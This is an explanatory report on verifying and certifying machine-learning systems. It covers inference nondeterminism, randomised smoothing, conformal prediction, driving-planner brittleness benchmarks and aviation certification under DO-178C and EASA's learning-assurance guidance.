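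Tiny differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers then continued from different words.

Researchers tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's score on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, neither varied on that exam. The scores of the two models that don't write long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points even with 16-bit numbers.

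Rounding also affects answers at higher temperatures, so recording the seed may not be enough to reproduce them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *CoRun* (2026) reports gaps of up to 70% between a hosted model's best and worst scores in runs that were supposed to be identical. A safety test on one set-up is therefore weaker evidence about another than it appears, even with the same model and prompts.

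### Making the answers repeatable

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic. When Thinking Machines used routines whose order doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result with SGLang, a program for running language models. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

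Estimates of how much repeatability slows a system differ widely. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request had to use the slower routines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead with custom-written routines.

Besides batch size, results can vary when a server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, comparing the models' token scores bit by bit. Three of the four passed every comparison with one Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every test category with a Gemma model.

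Their own program, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof in two parts. The first part assumes that each operation on the graphics processor gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch, and proves from this that scheduling and stored results never change a request's scores. The second part proves the assumption for the operations Vosti uses. This is assume-guarantee reasoning about the software that runs an opaque model, and it doesn't require understanding the model's weights. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it is slower than the normal modes of the other two programs.

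Qin and colleagues point out that a program can satisfy their definition and still calculate the wrong scores. Repeatability lets engineers replay a failure, but each test covers only one prompt. Image generators may not even be repeatable yet, since *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known equivalent fix that anyone has evaluated.

### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomness can also make a proof possible. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose local robustness engineers can certify:

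1. Make many copies of the input and add different random noise to each. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Take a classifier with two classes, and let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that it labels "dog". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is more than half, the majority answer remains "dog" for every input closer than

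R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, so most of the votes carry over. Cohen and colleagues found the classifier that would lose the most votes, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. After a change of size d, its winning share is

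Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With the numbers above, a change of 0.3 leaves "dog" with 75% of the vote, and a change of 0.64 leaves it with half. Any other classifier that starts with 90% keeps at least as many votes after the same change. The formula is still safe with more than two classes, because the worst case is that all the other votes go to a single rival.

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, each of which is scaled from 0 to 1. Under a limit of 0.64, one value can change by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values can change by about five steps each.

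The proof doesn't depend on how the original classifier works. Engineers don't need its weights, only the ability to run it many times, which is why *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as a black-box method. Smoothing is a clear exception to the belief that opaque and randomised systems are harder to verify.

### What sampling limits

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the true share that would get a different answer could still be about 6.9 in 100,000. This is the 3/p rule, with 6.9 in place of 3 to raise the confidence from 95% to 99.9%. The engineers can then claim only that p is at least 0.99993, so the R they can certify is at most about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. With 10,000 samples the limit is 3.2σ, and certifying 5σ would take about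 24 million samples.

More noise raises the limit but also hides the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give these certified accuracies for one classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10), using 10,000 samples:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% |

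The zero in the first row comes from the sampling limit, since 3.2 × 0.25 is only 0.8. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, which adds about 60% to the computation.

### Results on large photographs

ImageNet's photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's and fall into 1,000 classes. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on them at full resolution. Many later methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then classify the result. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues also train the classifier on cases where the cleaning goes badly wrong.

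| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | Not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 images. On a larger sample, the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 82%.

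Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images this way at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. A later method that uses a diffusion model took 52 minutes for a single image, according to Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. Their own network, which cleans and classifies in one step, needed on average 85 times less computation than the diffusion approach and raised certified accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing by approximating the network near each input with a linear function, though this makes the method less independent of the network's internals.

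### Smoothing compared with exact verification

| | Randomised smoothing | Exact verification |
|---|---|---|
| Large example | 857 million parameters (Sun and colleagues' denoiser and classifier) | 138 million parameters (VGG16, on selected problems) |
| What engineers need | The classifier's outputs | Its weights and structure |
| What the guarantee covers | The majority answer over noisy copies | The network itself |
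| Chance of a false certificate | Up to 0.1% per image, at the usual setting | None, if the verifier is sound |

Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, so an engineer who certifies 1,000 images may get about one false certificate. The certificate also describes an ideal vote over all possible noise, while a product can count only a limited number of votes. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier answered in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also alter an image to make the classifier abstain, so a car that used such a classifier would need a safe way to respond when it abstains.

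The two methods also usually protect against different changes. Exact verifiers typically limit the change to each pixel value, while smoothing limits the total size of the change. To cover a change of up to 2/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a smoothed classifier needs a radius of 0.43. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, close to the 66.0% that Kaulen's standard network achieved with exact verification. For changes of up to 8/255, a smoothed classifier needs a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certified only 8.8% of images at 1.75, compared with 35.5% for exact verification.

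For small images and small changes to every pixel, exact verification gives a firmer guarantee than smoothing and covers at least as many images. Smoothing is more useful when the network is too large or its design too unusual for a verifier. Both methods guarantee only local robustness.

### Probabilities about the future

In randomised smoothing, engineers add the noise themselves, so they know its distribution exactly. They rarely know the exact distribution of randomness that comes from the environment, so their guarantees then depend on assumptions about future conditions.

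Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of an outcome from a model that lists a system's states and the probability of each move between them. Consider a robot that tries to dock with a charger. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, fails harmlessly with probability 0.09 and damages the robot with probability 0.01. After a harmless failure it tries again. If x is the probability of eventual damage, then

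x = 0.01 + 0.09x, so x = 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%.

This covers every possible sequence of attempts without sampling. For a larger system, the tool solves one such equation per state. Where a choice isn't random, such as an operator's decision, the tool can calculate the result for the worst choice. The answer is reliable only if the listed probabilities remain accurate in use and depend only on the current state. If dust on the charger makes every attempt after the first riskier, 1.1% is too low.

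Conformal prediction needs no model of the system. Suppose engineers measure the error of a camera's distance estimates on 99 test images and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the others. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th of the original errors is therefore at least 95%. If that 95th error is 3 metres, the engineers can report every new distance as "within 3 metres" and expect to be right at least 95% of the time.

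This statistical method works for any network because it uses only the outputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV uses it for larger networks. The key assumption is that the new cases resemble the test cases, or more precisely that all the cases were equally likely to have come in any order. Results on summer images are therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform in snow. The 95% is also an average, so the estimates could be right 99% of the time by day and much less often at night. To guarantee an error rate of one in a million this way, engineers would need at least 999,999 test cases.

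### Diversity as a safeguard

Majority voting among different versions of a system also uses variation. If three versions are each wrong on 10% of inputs, the majority is wrong on 2.8% when the versions fail independently, but on 10% when they always fail together.

Programs written separately can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program was tested on a million inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255, a difference far too large to be chance. Although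 the students had worked apart, some of them had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

AI models may have even more in common, since developers often use similar designs and overlapping training data. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and used different designs. An engineer who uses one model to check another therefore has to measure how often both miss the same fault.

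### Why many randomised defences failed

Researchers have also tried to protect classifiers by adding randomness, such as by randomly resizing each image or switching off random neurons. The idea is that attackers can't prepare for random choices they haven't seen. Many of these defences did well in their designers' tests but much worse against later attacks.

Designers often tested randomised image classifiers with attacks meant for fixed networks. These attacks calculate which small change to the image would most increase the network's error. If the network is different on every run, the answer changes each time and the attack makes little progress. But an attacker who knows the design can simulate many draws, average the results and look for a change that works on most of them. In these cases, the randomness slowed the attack without making the classifier much more robust.

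Repeated attempts help the attacker too. If an altered image fools the classifier on 5% of draws, an attacker who can submit it 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Security engineers have long had a rule against relying on an attacker's ignorance. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the nineteenth century that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Smoothing meets that standard within its certified radius, because its proof covers every change of the permitted size, including one chosen by an attacker who has the network's weights and knows how the noise is generated.

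## Whether designs that are easier to verify are more brittle

The guarantee from randomised smoothing holds only within its certified radius. All proofs have limits like this, so a system designed to be easy to prove safe might work well within those limits but fail just outside them. Engineers call a system brittle if it fails sharply when conditions differ slightly from those it was designed or trained for.

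A system can be accurate in normal conditions and still be brittle, meaning that its performance drops sharply when conditions change. Suppose one detector finds 90% of pedestrians on a clear day and 88% in light rain, while another finds 98% and 60%. The second is more accurate on clear days but much more brittle in rain. It might still cope better than the first with darkness, so anyone calling a system brittle needs to specify the change in conditions.

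People who argue that verifiable designs are brittle often merge three claims: that readable models are less accurate, that provably robust models are less accurate, and that systems built to a fixed specification fail outside it. Only the third is directly about brittleness. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) report in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the car industry generally treats the choice between modular and end-to-end designs as a trade-off between explainability and safety.

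### Readable models and accuracy

Rudin's argument that readable models need not be less accurate is strongest for data in which each input has a meaning, although large pretrained networks now lead by a few points there. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) offers some further support. It describes a program that learns readable rules for scoring a car's possible paths. In simulations where other cars repeated their recorded movements, the learned rules beat rules written by experts in six of nine kinds of scenario and tied in two. When the other cars could react, the learned rules won in five and tied in two.

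In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe doubt that a fully readable driving system is practical, because rules and decision trees may miss the nuances of traffic. They recommend readable models for decisions and opaque ones for perception. This is reasonable, but they offer no measurements, and a difference of a few points in accuracy under familiar conditions would not show which kind of model copes better with unfamiliar ones.

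### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 models that classify large photographs and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to a formula fitted to one type of attack, the change to a photograph needed to fool a model shrinks by about two-thirds when accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. With illustrative numbers, it works like this:

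- One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time.
- Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01. The average then has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the typical average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

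Any highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to this attack, even if it is trained on more data. When the strong feature is wrong, as it is in 5% of cases, the classifier has to follow the weak features instead, and the attack makes ordinary cases look exactly like those 5%. With these numbers, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate without the attack is at most 19% accurate under it. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variant in which the best possible classifier is 94.4% accurate, while a robust one is 88.0% accurate.

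The example depends on classes that overlap once an attacker has shifted the features. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images overlap in this way. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack can change each value by at most 0.031, so an altered image stays closer to the original than to any training image of another class. They proved that if whole classes are separated this well, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

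That classifier measures the distance to every possible image of each class, and nobody has all those images. So the proof shows that the conflict isn't inevitable when images are well separated, but it doesn't show how to train a network that avoids it. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the gap. The amount of data may matter too. According to *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review of earlier work, training against attacks may raise accuracy with few training images but is likely to lower it with many.

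In practice, the accuracy gap is still wide. Kaulen's provably trained networks classified about 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained for changes of up to 8/255, whereas good ordinary networks exceed 95%. But Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network trained against attacks, without any proof, reached about 94% accuracy and kept about 74% under strong attack. Their network was much larger and learned from far more images, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even so, they suggest that much of the lost accuracy comes from making a network easy to prove things about, and less from making it robust.

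None of this makes provably robust networks more brittle. They are less brittle than ordinary ones under the small changes their proofs cover, though the proofs don't apply to fog or snow. Tsipras and colleagues also found that robust networks' internal features tend to match human perception better, so robustness and readability may sometimes support each other.

### Failing outside the specification

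The best-known examples of systems that failed outside their specification are expert systems, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that applied hundreds of handwritten rules. One of them, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, specialists rated 65% of its treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for treatments chosen by five Stanford faculty specialists.

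In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy described how MYCIN failed just outside the area its rules covered. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, but MYCIN had no rules about patients dying or about events unfolding over time.

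Neural networks also fail in unfamiliar conditions, often because they have learned a shortcut, a clue that happens to work in the training data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those hospitals but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the two, so the hospital was a useful clue for X-rays from those two systems but not for X-rays from a new one.

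*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) connects these shortcuts to the dispute about accuracy. Training that discourages shortcuts often lowers accuracy in familiar conditions, because the shortcuts work there. Some of the accuracy that a more robust model loses might therefore have disappeared in use anyway.

### Driving planners on routine roads

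MYCIN and the pneumonia network did different jobs, so comparing them can't show which approach is more brittle. Driving planners allow a closer comparison because researchers have run rule-based and learned ones on the same tests.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The simulator gives each planner an exact map and the true positions of other road users, then lets it drive for 15 seconds. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a planner that causes a crash usually scores zero.

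Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, follows the centre of a lane. At each step it simulates 15 options, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, and takes the best. The simulation keeps all other road users at their current speed and direction. If the best option leads to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes. PDM-Closed scored 92 when other cars reacted to it and 93 when they repeated their recorded movements. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73, less than the 77 and 76 scored by a formula published in 2000 for following the car in front.

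The learned planners were better at predicting where a human would drive. But once they controlled the car, small errors took it into situations missing from their training data, where they made larger errors. One planner that predicted human driving especially well let the car drift off the road.

The test favoured PDM-Closed in two ways. PDM-Closed chose between its options using a score very similar to nuPlan's own. The reacting cars also followed the same formula that PDM-Closed uses to control its speed, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may give such planners an unfair advantage. The reacting traffic can't explain the whole lead, though, since PDM-Closed did just as well when other cars replayed recorded movements.

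Learned planners have since caught up on these routine scenarios. *CaRL* (2025) reports scores of 93.1 with reacting traffic and 93.9 with recorded traffic for a planner trained by trial and error, using a reward its designers had adjusted to match nuPlan's score. They don't recommend that reward for general use.

### Driving planners in rare situations

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, added obstacles, jaywalkers and required lane changes to nuPlan scenes. Their test, interPlan, has 80 scenarios, and none of the planners had trained on them:

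| Planner | Type | Routine scenarios | Rare scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| Car-following formula | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

Every planner was brittle under this test. PDM-Closed lost 50 points but still came first. It kept 46% of its routine score, compared with 34% for DTPP and 15% for GameFormer. PDM-Closed typically stopped behind an accident and stayed there because it can't change lanes, whereas several learned planners often hit other vehicles or left the road.

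Some of PDM-Closed's other failures happened because it looks only a fixed two seconds ahead when it compares speeds. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that limit. PDM-Closed scored 48 with jaywalkers, while the simpler formula scored 66.

Better forecasts would not have helped PDM-Closed much overall, because it was limited more by the manoeuvres it could choose from than by missing information. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave it perfect knowledge of how others would move, and its score on the rare scenarios rose only from 42.5 to 47.0.

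*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule-based planner, RAD, that can perform those manoeuvres. RAD searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and may briefly enter the oncoming lane when something blocks the way. It also considers a set of typical paths taken from human driving. RAD scored 72 on interPlan, while the best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 40. This suggests that PDM-Closed was brittle largely because of its particular rules, not because it used rules at all. But RAD's designers knew which situations PDM-Closed had failed in, so RAD's score is weaker evidence of how it would handle situations nobody has anticipated.

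Rules did worse when the traffic changed. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the formula-driven cars with cars controlled by a neural network trained to behave like human drivers. On nuPlan's hard scenarios, the order reversed:

| Driver | Formula-driven traffic | Human-like traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
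| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The new traffic uses the same type of network as Diffusion Planner, which might favour that planner. But the recorded human's score also rose by 17 points, which suggests that the new traffic is more realistic. On a random sample of scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed slightly ahead, with 90.6 against 88.5.

All these planners received perfect information about their surroundings. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested planners without it. He kept the perception of UniAD, the jointly trained chain of networks, and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 textbook methods. He did no tuning for the test, which used 436 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator.

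Nine of the 16 beat UniAD's own planner and seven did worse. The best scored 41.8 against UniAD's 32.0, although a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit one in 13. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's against cars that steered straight at it, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't include the turn.

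These studies compare readable planners with learned ones without attempting to prove any of them safe, so they are only indirect evidence about verified systems. RAD, for example, is still readable, but its extra routes and exceptions would give a verifier many more cases to check than PDM-Closed's 15 options.

### When caution becomes a hazard

A car that never moves satisfies a specification that only forbids causing collisions. PDM-Closed came close to this in interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios, where Hallgarten and colleagues measured both safety and progress:

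| Planner | Avoided collisions | Reached the goal lane |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 100% | 0% |
| DTPP | 93% | 33% |
| GameFormer | 87% | 30% |
| Car-following formula with lane changes | 80% | 52% |

PDM-Closed still scored 62 out of 100 on these scenarios because the benchmark also rewards comfort and keeping a safe distance. That score probably overstates how well it would serve a passenger who needs to take an exit. Adding a simple lane-changing rule to the car-following formula produced the most progress but also more crashes, partly because the rule sometimes relied on cars approaching from behind to brake, and they did not.

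Driving slowly can also put a car in danger. In some of Look's scenarios where another car steers toward the planner's car, UniAD's faster planner had already passed when the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was still in its path. Caution wasn't the main reason for the textbook planner's overall lead. Its advantage was 14.6 points where the two planners drove at similar speeds and only 4.0 where it was much slower.

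Engineers can reduce unnecessary stops by giving a safety check more than one path to choose from. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) ran PDM-Closed alongside a partly learned planner, FlowDrive*. A shared check rejects any path it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and the car makes an emergency stop only if both paths fail. The combined system caused 40 collisions in 1,118 routine scenarios without the check and 16 with it.

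Emergency braking took up 0.12% of driving time, or about 20 seconds in 4.6 hours, compared with 0.31% when FlowDrive* drove alone under the same check. On interPlan, the combination scored 54, about ten points more than either planner alone. The collision count includes only crashes classed as the car's fault under the benchmark's rules, so it may miss some in which another driver hits the car from behind after a needless stop.

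People also start to ignore a system that intervenes too often. Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions uses simple, readable rules, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of its safety alerts. Uber's engineers responded similarly to false alarms when they added the one-second delay before braking. A proof that a safeguard works helps little once someone disables it, so engineers need to measure how often it intervenes without good reason and specify the progress the system must make.

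### Whether there is a general trade-off

The evidence does not show that easier verification always makes a system more brittle. The trade-off varies by task and is worst for image classifiers, where training them to make proofs easier greatly reduces their ordinary accuracy but makes them more resistant to small changes in the image. For planners that receive a list of objects, the result depends on how conditions change. Rule-based planners have done better with rare obstacles, while learned planners have done better with human-like traffic in hard scenarios.

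People can sometimes predict where a brittle system will fail if they can read it. Dauner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that PDM-Closed could not change lanes, a year before Hallgarten and colleagues measured how much this hurt its performance. Ghosh and colleagues later fixed the problem by adding rules. Nobody could have learned by reading the pneumonia network's weights that it relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, and this came to light only when the network was tested on X-rays from another hospital.

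## What certification rules ask of AI designs

Reading a system and testing it can each miss faults that the other finds, so the authorities that approve aircraft software ask for both. American and European authorities accept the same standard, DO-178C, published in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. The levels run from A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to E, where the standard sets no requirements.

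### Tracing and testing every decision

At Level A, developers refine the software requirements until they are detailed enough to program from. They then link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. These links also let developers trace code back to its requirements. Code that can't be traced to any requirement may do something nobody asked for.

The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight. Four tests are enough:

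| Test | Lever pulled | Wheels spinning | Weight on gear | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, 1 and 3 only in the wheels, and 3 and 4 only in the weight. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would fail. Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Any gap means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code has an unintended function.

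The four-leaf braking tree described earlier could meet both demands, because each branch corresponds to a rule and a few tests exercise them all. A neural network can't meet the first demand, and it meets the second too easily. Its code is a few loops that multiply, add and apply ReLU, and the same lines run for every weight. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a study in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". That coverage doesn't show whether the network gives the right answers. Treating each neuron as a decision wouldn't help much, because a handful of inputs might switch every neuron both on and off, yet there are far too many combinations of on and off neurons to test them all.

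Tracing fails because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error over all the examples. One weight may affect every output, so nobody can say which requirement it serves. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this problem for Level D, where faults have only minor effects, by treating the trained network as a detailed requirement from which programmers write the code. This works only because Level D has no objectives for detailed requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything. It does not make the network easier to understand.

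### Separation as a way to reduce the work

Modular design can reduce the work needed to meet DO-178C. If software of different levels shares a computer and one part could disturb another, developers have to build all of it to the highest level. Partitioning, which isolates the parts from each other, removes that need. DO-178B, the previous edition, says partitioning can "potentially reduce the effort of the software verification process". The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists partitioning with two other architectural measures, safety monitoring and dissimilar versions of the same software.

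In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) argue that a system using neural networks could reach Level C by combining independently developed networks with a monitor. Their experimental system reads airport signs through a camera, and could warn the crew or brake if the aircraft were about to cross a holding position without permission. Two networks look for signs independently. They have different designs, programming languages and developers, and each was trained on images from a different flight simulator. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap by less than 32% of their combined area. With this design, each network needs to meet only Level D.

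The argument depends on the networks seldom making the same mistake, and having different people write the programs did not ensure that in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Both networks here learned from simulated images, so a real runway could cause both to fail at once. The case for Level C would be much stronger with a measurement of how often they are wrong together.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to replace the evidence that can't be obtained from a neural network. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's early reasoning that assurance should shift to the data and the training because they determine what a network does. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out objectives for developers who want approval.

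Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through matching tests. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, developers must:

1. Define what the learned part must do and the conditions in which it must do it.
2. Collect data that represent those conditions, and check the labels and coverage.
3. Train the network and test it on data kept apart from the training.
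4. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion hasn't made it worse.
5. Test the installed version and the whole system against the original requirements.

For example, the data requirements for the runway sign system say that its datasets must include three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, height and sideways position. Dmitriev and colleagues tag the images so that engineers can trace each one to these requirements, much as they would trace code. There are 1,296 combinations of these conditions, but not all of them are required as the rules are written, so a dataset could meet every requirement without any images of Boston's airport in fog at dusk.

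EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data. The simplest such limit uses n independent test examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If a network is wrong on 2% of 10,000 test images, its true error rate is at most 3.2% with 95% confidence. Shrinking the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million test images. Like conformal prediction, this calculation works for any network, but only if the images the network processes in service come from the same source as the test images.

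Explainability is a separate demand, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe two kinds in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers and auditors need to understand the network well enough to find faults and justify its behaviour, and pilots need to understand its outputs well enough to use them. Developers might choose a more interpretable design or show which parts of an image influenced the output. If they can't fully explain the network's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. In 2021 it spoke of opening the black box "as much as practicable", so it strongly prefers transparency but doesn't make it a condition of approval.

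Formal methods are optional too. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them among the techniques EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence. EASA published a study of formal methods with Collins Aerospace in 2023, and a separate research project on robustness used ACAS Xu as one of its test cases. A proof of local robustness would fit EASA's objectives well, since they include stability under small changes to the input.

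Even so, EASA will initially accept learned parts, including neural networks, only below Levels A and B, the highest levels, and only if they were trained before use on labelled examples. It also refuses to lower a learned part's level just because the part sits inside a larger system, so it is doubtful that EASA would accept the argument for the two sign readers. The concept paper reports that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

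### Rules still in draft

EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, extending it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

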